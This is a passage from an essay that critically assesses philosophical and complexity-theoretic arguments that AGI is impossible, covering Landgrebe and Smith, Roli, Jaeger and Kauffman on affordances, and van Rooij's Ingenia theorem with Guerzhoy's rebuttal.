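Landgrebe and Smith could better reply that weather programs use known equations for the motion of air, whereas nobody has such equations for the brain. But in 2023 Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from about four decades of weather data, without anyone programming the equations of air flow into it. (Earlier scientists had used the equations to help fill gaps in the data.) GraphCast beat the leading conventional system on about 90% of the measures compared. Its errors still grow the further ahead it forecasts, but it shows that a very useful model of a complex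 system can be learned from data without anyone writing the model down. Neither chaos nor non-ergodicity settles whether learned models can cover enough of what people do for AGI.

### Their view of LLMs

Landgrebe and Smith kept their position after the success of ChatGPT. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) applies the original arguments to LLMs and adds a discussion of practical know-how and a chapter on the limits of physics. They regard an LLM as a very long equation that computes likely continuations of a text. In their view it is still narrow AI, however many subjects it covers, because it can respond only to matters within its training material.

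Landgrebe and Smith attribute much of the success of LLMs on standard tests to overlap between the tests and the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They report that OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after an audit of 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, and found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. The memorised solutions are good evidence that scores were too high, but some of the flaws lowered scores, because the tests rejected programs that worked. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

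Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that LLMs will fail on word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false. LLMs constantly handle long sentences that nobody has written before, and an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture with a proof that was not in any training text. The prediction is more plausible if it concerns new *kinds* of situation. But then its defenders need to say in advance what counts as a new kind, or they could explain away any success by calling the situation a familiar kind.

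### The objection from the physical brain

Every argument in this family faces the objection that people exercise the ability in question with their brains and bodies, which are physical systems, so some physical systems can have it. Descartes would deny that brains and bodies are enough. Anyone who accepts that they are has to give up the claim that no physical system could have the ability, along with any argument that would count equally against brains. For example, if no finite mechanism that learns from the past could cope with changing surroundings, people couldn't either.

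Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, suspects that Landgrebe and Smith use "coping" in two senses here. If coping requires an adequate model of one's surroundings, and complex surroundings have no such model, then people do not cope with them. If coping requires less, a computer might cope too. When Simon set out the argument from coping step by step, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that it was flawed but denied that it was theirs.

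The objection shows that a *digital computer* could have the ability only with the further premise that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would supply this premise. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that this is a conjecture, not a theorem. Someone who thinks that brains exceed computers can therefore consistently accept that brains are physical. But they should say which physical process in the brain a computer cannot approximate closely enough, and why thinking depends on it.

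Landgrebe and Smith explicitly say that a complex system's behaviour is computable once someone knows its equations and starting state. They claim that nobody can obtain these for a brain, which has roughly 10^26 interacting particles. This claim of infeasibility is much weaker than the comparison with the halting problem suggested. It is very plausible for a particle-by-particle copy of a brain, but it has little bearing on a machine that reaches similar results in another way.

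Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only a single path and could not forecast an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not forecast it either. With suitable senses and limbs, the simulation should cope about as well as that person did.

The existence of brains also leaves open whether people could ever *build* such a system. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that since evolution produced human intelligence, people can produce AI. Landgrebe and Smith answer that evolution had no plan and that nobody knows how to reproduce its pressures. They think emulating evolution would be even harder than emulating intelligence. They are right that evolution's success does not guarantee that engineers will succeed. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them, so intelligence can arise without the kind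 of model that step 3 requires. Engineers can also train a neural network without first modelling the finished system. The brain's existence does not show whether such training could reach general intelligence with a feasible amount of data and computation.

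## Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman: finding uses nobody listed

Landgrebe and Smith thought that no fixed model could keep up with a child who learns to swim. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a more specific argument from a similar idea. Roli is a computer scientist at the University of Bologna, Jaeger is a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, and Kauffman is a theoretical biologist in Seattle. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what a situation offers an agent, for good or ill. For example, a step lets a person climb, and a locked door keeps them out.

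The affordances that matter most in the argument are uses of objects. A screwdriver drives screws, but it also opens paint tins, wedges doors and scrapes putty off windows. An engine block powers a car, but it could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack (with the bottles in the cylinder bores) or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

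1. General intelligence requires finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can discover only what follows from the categories its designers gave it.
4. So no algorithm can find new affordances as organisms do, and AGI is impossible within "the current algorithmic frame" of AI research.

Step 1 is reasonable, since a plumber who could use each tool only for its official purpose would struggle with many jobs. The other steps need closer examination.

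### What "cannot list" means

Roli and colleagues call the uses of an object "indefinite", meaning that nobody can know them all beforehand. They do not insist that the uses are infinite, and an infinite range would not be an obstacle for a machine, as De Mol's adding machine shows.

Kauffman has sometimes made a stronger claim. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), he and two colleagues describe the potential uses of a biological part as "indefinite and unorderable", and conclude that no algorithm could list them. Mathematics does have a precise notion of a collection that no algorithm can list, which *artificial but not intelligent a critical analysis of ai and agi* (2023) applies to AI. Take the computable functions that give an answer for every whole number, and suppose that some program lists them all as *g*₁, *g*₂, *g*₃ and so on. Now define

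$$h(n) = g_n(n) + 1$$

This function is computable and always gives an answer, but it differs from *g*₁ at 1, from *g*₂ at 2, and so on down the list. So the list was incomplete, and the same construction gives a function missing from any longer list.

Nobody has given a comparable proof about screwdrivers. Even if someone did, it would not put any particular use beyond a computer's reach. Each function in the example has a finite program, which a universal machine can run. A computer can even list *all* programs. It just cannot pick out exactly those that always give an answer. In the same way, a simple program could eventually print every string of 29 letters and spaces, including "crack a coconut on its corner". There are

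$$27^{29} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{41}$$

such strings, so nobody would want to wait for it. But a finite code can express any use that a person could put into words. The hard part is picking a good one in time, which is the frame problem again and supports a claim of infeasibility at most.

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The world is not a theorem*, argue that set theory does not apply to affordances. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) bases this claim on the axiom that two sets are equal if and only if they have the same members. It argues that nobody can apply the axiom to the uses of a screwdriver, because nobody can list them. But the axiom does not require anyone to list a set's members. Nobody can list the real numbers either, and mathematicians reason about sets of them all the time.

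A better reason for doubt is that "use of a screwdriver" is vague, since it is unclear whether, for example, balancing one on your nose counts. But mathematics has ways of dealing with vagueness. *Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) treats an affordance as a relation between an actor, an object and an environment, and describes it with "rough sets", which separate the cases that certainly belong from those that only might. This formalism starts from properties that somebody has chosen, so it does not help with a use that depends on a property nobody thought of.

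If step 2 is a claim about prediction, it is clearly true. Nobody in 1850 could have predicted that a screwdriver would be used to prise open a mobile phone. But this limit applies to people as well as machines. To use a screwdriver on a phone, one only has to see the possibility when the phone breaks.

### Whether a program is stuck with its categories

The argument therefore depends mainly on step 3. Roli and colleagues say that a program needs an "ontology", a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations, and that everything it finds follows deductively from this stock. They grant that a planning program could work out how to open a coconut with an engine block if it had the information that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. But they say it could not deduce this use from the block's use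 as a paperweight.

That is true, but it matters less than it seems to. The uses don't need to follow from one another if they all follow from more general facts. The block's weight, hardness and shape affect everything it can be used for, including uses nobody has thought of.

The authors compare a program's possibilities to LEGO bricks, which fit together only in fixed ways. Someone with sticky tape and a cutter can ignore those ways, and they think no program could represent what then becomes possible. This depends on how the program represents a brick. Suppose that it treats a brick as a solid block of 32 × 16 × 10 one-millimetre cubes, each of which a cutter may remove or leave. That makes 5,120 cubes and

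$$2^{5120} \approx 10^{1541}$$

possible results. To the nearest millimetre, they include every shape anyone could cut from the block, though the programmer listed none of them.

Roli and colleagues would probably say that the programmer had defined these shapes implicitly. They say the same about deep learning. A trained network may discover patterns that nobody specified, but its designers chose the input variables, the training set-up and the measure of success. They point out that a program can surprise people while following its rules. All this is correct, but it sets a standard that people may not meet either. The human eye also has a fixed set of light-sensitive cells, yet people form new concepts. And if a discovery does not count when it follows from facts the finder already had, then an engineer who works out from the laws of mechanics that the block will crack the nut has not made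 a discovery either.

Roli and colleagues have a stronger case against closed simulations. In Avida, a computer model of evolution, small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and some of them have become parasites. Roli and colleagues reply that these "organisms" can live only on things already defined in the simulation as possible food. They are right that a simulated creature can't exploit a property its world lacks.

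A program connected to the physical world does not have this limit. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell at the University of Sussex let an evolutionary algorithm choose the connections between transistors on a real circuit board, and rewarded circuits that oscillated. Some of the successful circuits were radio receivers rather than oscillators. They used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from a nearby computer. The algorithm had found a use for the board that its designers had not foreseen and that it could not represent, because its only variables were switch settings.

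### The robot and the coconut

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block to help. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register something hard and sharp. But they ask how it would know that the block's hardness matters and its sliding to the left does not. If the task takes several steps, and no step shows that the robot is getting closer, they think it can succeed only by luck.

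Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman are right about blind search. Suppose the robot's task takes six steps, with 50 options at each, and every attempt takes ten seconds. Trying all 50⁶ (about 15.6 billion) sequences would take nearly 5,000 years. If the robot can tell after each step whether it chose correctly, it needs at most 300 attempts, or 50 minutes. So a great deal depends on whether it can get such hints.

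General knowledge and simulation can help a robot find uses nobody listed. The robot in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) models the scene in a physics simulator, changes a tool's properties and tests which changes affect success. It then looks for an available object with the properties that matter. It did better than the alternatives in three kinds of real-world task. This fairly directly answers the question of how a robot could know to look for something hard and sharp, though the method depends on the relevant property being among those the system varies.

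Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue that the whole difficulty arises because algorithms don't want anything. Nothing matters to an algorithm, they say, so it has no perspective from which an object could look useful. But their robot already has a goal, opening the coconut, which somebody gave it. Its problem in the story is that it cannot search well. Employees also spend much of their time on goals that other people set, and they improvise to reach them. A system that had only goals set by others would lack something that people have, and Roli and colleagues include setting one's own goals in their definition of general intelligence. But if AGI means handling the range of tasks that people handle, it is much less clear that the origin of the goals matters.

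### Relevance before rules

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a fuller account of why wanting should matter. "Relevance realization", a term used by co-author John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist in Toronto, means picking out what matters in a situation. They say that algorithms operate in a "small world", where every problem is already well defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where few are. Before anyone can apply a rule, something has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem. They argue that an algorithm for this step would run into a regress like the one Dreyfus described, so relevance realization cannot be an algorithm.

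In their view it comes from the way living things make themselves. A cell's enzymes help to build its molecules, including new enzymes, and help to maintain its membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, which keeps conditions inside the cell right for the enzymes to work. If this cycle stops, the cell dies, so things can be good or bad *for the cell*. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from a toxin is already picking out what is relevant, though it is not aware of anything.

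This argument differs from the claim that intelligence needs a body. Dreyfus thought a machine would need something like a human body, but on this account a bacterium's is enough and a humanoid robot's is not, because people build, repair and charge the robot. The argument also uses "complexity" in an unusual sense. Landgrebe and Smith count the weather as a complex system, but Jaeger and colleagues follow the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who reserved the word for systems containing a closed loop of processes that produce one another. A hurricane has no such loop, and adding more parts to a computer would not create one. Not everyone accepts such a sharp line. In the conversation *evolution as cosmic cognition dialogue with richard watson* (Segall, 2024), Segall and the biologist Richard Watson treat the organisation of living things as a matter of degree.

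The bacterium suggests how to stop the regress. Jaeger and colleagues say its responses are evolved habits with very little flexibility, formed by trial and error over countless generations. It inherited receptors for the relevant features, so it does not search for them. Training or design could give a machine a starting point too. A few lines of code could steer a small robot up a sugar gradient by making it change direction less often when the sugar is increasing. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the robot only mimics the bacterium, since nothing is good or bad for the robot. That may be true, but the difference would then no longer be one of ability.

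*Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) takes the opposite approach and treats the perception of affordances as a computation. In its account, a chair affords sitting whether or not anyone notices. The agent infers what it could do from limited sensory information, then chooses the action with the best combination of predicted benefit and confidence. This theoretical framework shows that affordances and computation are not obviously incompatible, but it does not show that a machine could match people.

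Self-maintenance may well explain how goals first arose, but it does not follow that every later judgement of relevance requires it. People can tell what is relevant to solving a crossword or checking someone else's tax return, though these tasks do little to keep them alive. This ability presumably grew out of older abilities that did help people survive, but that origin does not show that the ability still depends on self-maintenance.

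Both papers also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. They accept that a computer can simulate much of what organisms do, and claim only that some behaviour will always fall outside any given formal model. Gödel proved his theorem, but the comparison to it is only an analogy. Roli and colleagues also note that relevant statements about numbers that do not fit number theory are extremely rare in practice. If the behaviour a machine could not produce were as rare, the machine could still do almost everything people do.

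In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor attacks the claim that an AI system's actions do not arise from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. The contributor takes this to be an obscure word for memory, which an LLM has in its learned weights and in the text it is working on. That is unfair to Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, who mean that an organism's past activity built the organism itself. But it is a good objection to their statement that a system's inputs entirely determine its outputs. That statement leaves out what a model has learned, as Carchidi's claim about prompts did.

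In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that AI "agents" are not proper agents and that making a proper one would take new algorithms, materials and architecture. In July 2026, on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he still held that judging which problem is worth solving separates organisms from AI. It is hard to see what observation would settle this. Roli and colleagues had considered the objection that people might be unable to tell a sophisticated mimic from a true agent, which they called "quite serious". They replied that their theory explains more about organisms, such as how they repair themselves. That is a reason to call organisms agents, but it leaves open whether a mimic could do everything an AGI has to do.

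### Machines that improvise

Several groups tested improvised tool use in 2026. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) gave ten language models about 14,000 household problems that called for an unusual use of an object, such as cutting open a sealed box with the tip of a key. The models read descriptions of the available objects and their parts. On average they chose the intended object 51.5% of the time, but both the intended object and the intended part only 19.1% of the time. On the second measure, GPT-5.2 scored 18.2% and the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 25.9%. The models did better when the intended use was common, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar patterns.

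These low scores are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 wrote the test's catalogue of some 157,000 uses for about 3,800 objects, and each problem has one official answer, so a model that finds another workable solution gets no credit. The scores would also support step 4 only if they were well below people's scores on the same problems. And because every answer comes from the catalogue, the test cannot show whether a model would find a use that nobody had listed.

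A second study by the same group, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), used pictures. GPT-5.4 found the intended object and part in 19.2% of 333 problems, and the best model without special training did so in 24.0%. Training a small model on 868 other problems raised its score from 15.6% to 41.7%. The training and test problems had no scenes, objects or parts in common, so the model had learned something about how to look for uses, at least in problems of this type, rather than just memorising them.

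Robots also have to carry out the idea. *A²-VLA* (2026) describes a system that works out which parts of a tool a robot can use, and how. On a real robot, it succeeded in 46.0% of attempts with the tools in its training demonstrations and 35.3% with unfamiliar ones. A standard robot model succeeded in 22.0% with the familiar tools. In one simulated task, the system trained with one tool succeeded with new tools 56.2% of the time on average, but its success rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the tool. Training with five tools raised the average to 81.3%, and every new tool worked at least 78.7% of the time.

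Other systems do more than choose among existing tools. Penn Today's *Helping robotic arms solve problems using tools* describes VLMgineer, which designs tools for robot arms. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* that researchers at Berkeley gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. In under an hour, Astra built a physical simulation of the task, including how the sponge deforms, and then wrote a control program that worked on the real robot. In one test, the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. The researchers gave Astra a video of the failure, and it revised the simulation and the program. People chose the task and the tool, but no programmer wrote the simulation.

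In the case closest to the coconut, a robot running a Generalist AI model learned an action from one demonstration and used a banana in place of a brush, as Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки*. The company's GEN-1.5 model can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining, according to Wojciechowska (2026) in *Rewolucja w robotyce?*. A single success does not show how reliably the robot can improvise. Roli and colleagues could also say that the training and the demonstration had implicitly defined the banana's new use. But no engineer had to list "brush" among the uses of a banana, and a crow that learns a trick by watching another crow gets much the same help.

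## Van Rooij and colleagues: a proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned from data

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, believes that her team has a theorem about AGI, whereas Landgrebe and Smith only compared AGI to the halting problem, and Roli and colleagues only compared their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from examples of it. They call this result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build an AGI this way.

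Van Rooij and colleagues concede more than most authors who make this kind of argument. They assume that human thinking is a kind of computation, so a computer could in principle do it. They argue that engineers cannot produce such thinking by machine learning, where "cannot" means that the work would take far too long.

### Tractable problems and reductions

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, *n*. At a billion steps per second, a method that takes *n*³ steps solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one that takes 2^*n* steps would need about 40 trillion years.

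For many problems a solution is easy to check but seems hard to find. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) uses switches to explain one such problem, 3-SAT. Each rule in a list specifies positions for three switches, and a setting of all the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of those three is in its specified position. The problem is to decide whether any setting satisfies every rule. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going down the list, but each extra switch doubles the number of settings to search.

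NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether the two classes are the same. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so most computer scientists believe it is intractable.

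A reduction is the usual way to show that a problem is hard. Suppose someone has a fast method for finding twenty guests at any party who all know one another, and a friend needs to find twenty who are all strangers to one another. The friend can take a list of who knows whom, swap acquaintances and strangers, and use the same method. So if finding twenty mutual strangers is intractable, finding twenty mutual acquaintances must be too.

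### Dr Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues describe each situation as a string of *n* binary digits and each behaviour as a string of *m* binary digits. In every situation *s*, some of the possible behaviours, the set *B_s*, are ones that a person might display. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations paired with behaviours. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that chooses suitable behaviours slightly more often than chance:

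$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

Here *A*(*s*) is the behaviour her program chooses, *B* is the set of all behaviours, and the fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. The margin *ε*(*n*) only has to be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough. If 16 of 1,024 behaviours are suitable, guessing succeeds about 1.6% of the time. With *n* = 1,000 and *d* = 2, Dr Ingenia's program has to improve on this by one in a million. Her method can fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success, *δ*(*n*), is also non-negligible.

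She has other advantages over real engineers. Her examples contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also guarantee that a suitable program exists and allow that it may run quickly, so the only difficulty is finding it.

### The proof

The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to Dr Ingenia's. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples that pair a string *x* with a single digit *y*, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of length at most *k* predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that length does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible amount. The problem is to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given a standard assumption, even though the two cases are so far apart.

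Now suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method, *M*. Someone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Set *K* equal to *k*, and give *M* the samples, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the suitable behaviour.
2. Run *M* many times, and test each resulting program on fresh samples.
3. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

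In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted length can noticeably beat the coin, so the answer will almost certainly be right. In the "perfect" case, a good program exists, so *M* has a fair chance of finding one that beats the coin. If *M* succeeds in one run out of ten, then 44 runs give a 99% chance of at least one success, because 0.9^44 is a little under 0.01. Testing each program on 200,000 fresh samples very reliably distinguishes 51% accuracy from 50%. The whole procedure therefore takes polynomial time. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so *M* cannot exist.

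This procedure relies on random samples and can occasionally give the wrong answer, so assuming that P and NP differ would not be enough. The proof needs the stronger assumption that fast *randomised* algorithms, which may make random choices and err with a small probability, cannot solve every problem in NP. Computer scientists write this as NP ⊄ BPP. Hardly anyone doubts it, but nobody has proved it.

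### From the theorem to AGI

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They suppose that the real task is at least as hard as Dr Ingenia's, because real engineers have worse data than she does. They therefore consider any system that engineers produce within the next few decades "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, and call such systems "decoys" that will be wrong in exponentially many situations however much they improve.

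Van Rooij and colleagues extend this result to substantial parts of the mind, such as language or reasoning, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that engineers could not get round the theorem by having a machine learn the parts separately and then assembling them. If both steps were tractable, learning the whole would be tractable too, which the theorem rules out.

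A conversation illustrates why they think that success on a small scale will not last. With a vocabulary of 1,024 words, each word takes 10 binary digits to record. Someone who speaks 120 words a minute then adds 1,200 digits every minute. After only 27 words, or less than 14 seconds, the number of possible word sequences is

$$2^{270} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{81}$$

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After one minute it is about 10^361. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but leaving out the nonsense does not stop the growth. If on average only eight words could sensibly come next at each point, a minute of talk would still allow 8^120, or about 2 × 10^108, conversations.

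As with Descartes's organs, such numbers are an obstacle only to a machine that cannot generalise, and whether a learner can generalise depends on the rule it has to learn. Suppose the right response to a minute of talk is "yes" if an odd number of 1s appear in certain positions and "no" otherwise, and the learner doesn't know which positions count. There are 2^1,200 possible rules, but each example gives one equation about the hidden positions, and 1,210 random examples will almost certainly determine them all. A laptop could solve the equations in moments. But a good cipher can produce responses that no feasible method can predict from examples, even though a short program generates them. Turing's challenge with the Manchester computer relied on a rule of this second kind.

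### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails because *D* stands for two different things (*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, 2024). Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction they give *M* data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on such data, and then nobody could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. The reduction works only if *M* can learn from *every* distribution that a computer can sample quickly.

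The difference is easy to see in symbols. The proof shows, given its assumption, that

$$\forall M \; \exists D: \; M \text{ fails on } D$$

or that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. The conclusion about AGI needs

$$\forall M: \; M \text{ fails on } D_{\text{human}}$$

which says that every fast method fails on the human one. The second statement does not follow from the first. Similarly, every key fails to open some door, but it doesn't follow that no key opens yours.

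Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to label them. Machines learned to do this well more than a decade ago. To address the possible objection that they were just lucky, he adds that the same reasoning would make even the trivial task of telling dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness intractable.

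This objection to the proof seems decisive to me. It leaves a theorem about learning arbitrary efficiently computable rules from examples, which computer scientists already had good reason to think impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues say they made Dr Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so its difficulty is a lower limit on the real difficulty. But they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on distributions no human would ever produce.

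Their very low standard of success makes the problem worse. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no feasible method could beat blind guessing by even one in a million in complex situations. Twenty words picked at random are almost never a suitable reply, and current LLMs do far better than that in conversations much longer than a minute. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that such systems seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. Such tests may well find many differences from people, but a system can meet the theorem's standard without passing them.

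A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still rarely fail. For example, a program that failed in 2^900 out of 2^1,000 equally likely situations would fail less than once in 10^30 attempts, on average.

### Worst cases and the cases that occur

A problem is intractable in the worst case if every fast method fails on some of its instances, but the instances that people meet may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is 2-SAT, the version of the switch puzzle in which each rule names only two switches. If one of the two is in the wrong position, the other has to be in the right one. A solver can therefore try a switch one way, follow the forced moves until they stop or conflict, and try it the other way if they conflict, all in polynomial time. Every 2-SAT puzzle is also an instance of the general problem SAT, which allows rules of any length and is NP-hard, so we can't infer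 from the hardness of SAT that a particular instance is hard.

Chip designers routinely use software to solve SAT problems with hundreds of thousands of switches, which is possible because problems from real chips have structure that makes them easier to solve. In his blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow calls the general situation "Optiland", in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits that a proof of P = NP would promise, while codes stay unbreakable.

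Human behaviour has plenty of structure too. A chess player moves according to the rules, and the pictures that reach people's eyes are very unlike random dots. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown that human behaviour is unlearnable. He doesn't claim to have shown that this structure makes it learnable.

Much also depends on what the learner starts with. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do. A "learner" that ignored its data and printed that program would solve Dr Ingenia's problem for human behaviour. Nobody has the program, so this doesn't help engineers, but it shows that a strict impossibility proof for one distribution is the wrong thing to look for. The useful question is whether engineers can find a learner whose inductive biases (built-in tendencies) suit the human distribution well enough.

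Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. A network that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can therefore recognise it in another without new examples. This bias helps with photographs but would be useless for breaking codes. He accepts that the published proof does not fail because of inductive biases, since it covers learners with any bias. But a proof about human behaviour in particular would have to show that engineers could not build in a good enough bias. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever find a suitable bias.

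Children come to behave like people after a few years of experience. A defender of the theorem can explain this by saying that children inherit a brain already suited to the task. That is surely part of the explanation, but it implies that the learning is feasible from a good enough starting point, and the theorem gives no reason to think that only evolution can supply one.

### Repairs and later work

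One possible repair relies on the theorem's restriction of *D* to distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Human behaviour meets this condition if human thinking is a tractable computation. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated the restriction as significant. But it excludes very little. A computer can also quickly produce random gibberish paired with the outputs of a cipher, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything equally hard to learn.

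A more interesting repair would start from people's ability to carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, which van Rooij and colleagues mention for a different purpose. If people can run any algorithm, some of their behaviour might be as hard to learn as the worst cases in the theorem. Guerzhoy answers that the intermediate steps may be on the paper, which makes learning much easier, and that the algorithms people really use may all be close to ones already published as computer code. He agrees that a machine could not learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key. But another person couldn't predict them either, and a machine that encrypted messages with its own key would be behaving as people do.

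Guerzhoy's reply later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) then added an objection from evolution. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, and the Earth produced them by physical processes, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ. His earlier paper suggests a less drastic explanation, that the problem may be intractable in the worst case but evolution may have faced an easier case. Evolution also produced some creatures that talk without having a target to match, whereas Dr Ingenia has to match the behaviour of creatures that already exist.

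In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still maintain that AI systems "cannot scale". The paper also warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of minds. That warning has merit whether or not the theorem holds, because a system can behave like a person without working like one.

In earlier work, Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij modelled the problem that cognitive scientists face when they try to infer the processes behind a system's behaviour, and found that it too is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues still expect cognitive science to make progress, and recommend slow, careful theorising. This raises a question of consistency, because if scientists can make progress on an intractable problem by concentrating on the cases they encounter, engineers may be able to do the same.

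Vatsal Sharan and a co-author have also proved a limit on AI. On their definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoner, because there are tasks that a person can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. Their theorem avoids the ambiguity in the Ingenia theorem because they define "human-level". But its proof resembles Gödel's and Turing's, and it concerns systems that people trust to be accurate, a condition people themselves don't meet.

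### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems changed part of the background to all this. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially. More exactly, there is some constant *c* greater than 0 such that every method needs at least

$$2^{cn}$$

steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. This is stronger than saying that 3-SAT is intractable, because a cost can outgrow every polynomial without being exponential. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

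On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that the program Lean had checked. Anthropic published a refutation by one of its own models. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, their blog, covered the news two days later in a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation". According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in roughly

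$$e^{\,n/\sqrt{\log n}}$$

steps. The square root grows without limit, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis had ruled out. It grows extremely slowly, however, and the total is still far greater than any polynomial. The practical effect is nil. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10,000 switches.

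The Ingenia theorem relies only on the assumption about randomised polynomial-time algorithms, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new methods are much too slow to cast doubt on that assumption, so they don't affect the theorem as a statement about learning from arbitrary distributions.

The refutation does weaken the step from "intractable" to "astronomical". Van Rooij and colleagues say that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity will consume an astronomical amount of resources, but NP-hardness, together with their assumption, shows only that the cost outgrows every polynomial. How much that means in practice varies a great deal. For *n* = 1,024, or a little under a minute of talk in the earlier example, three such costs are

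$$n^{\log_2 \log_2 n} = 10^{10}, \qquad n^{\log_2 n} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}, \qquad 2^n \approx 1.8 \times 10^{308}$$

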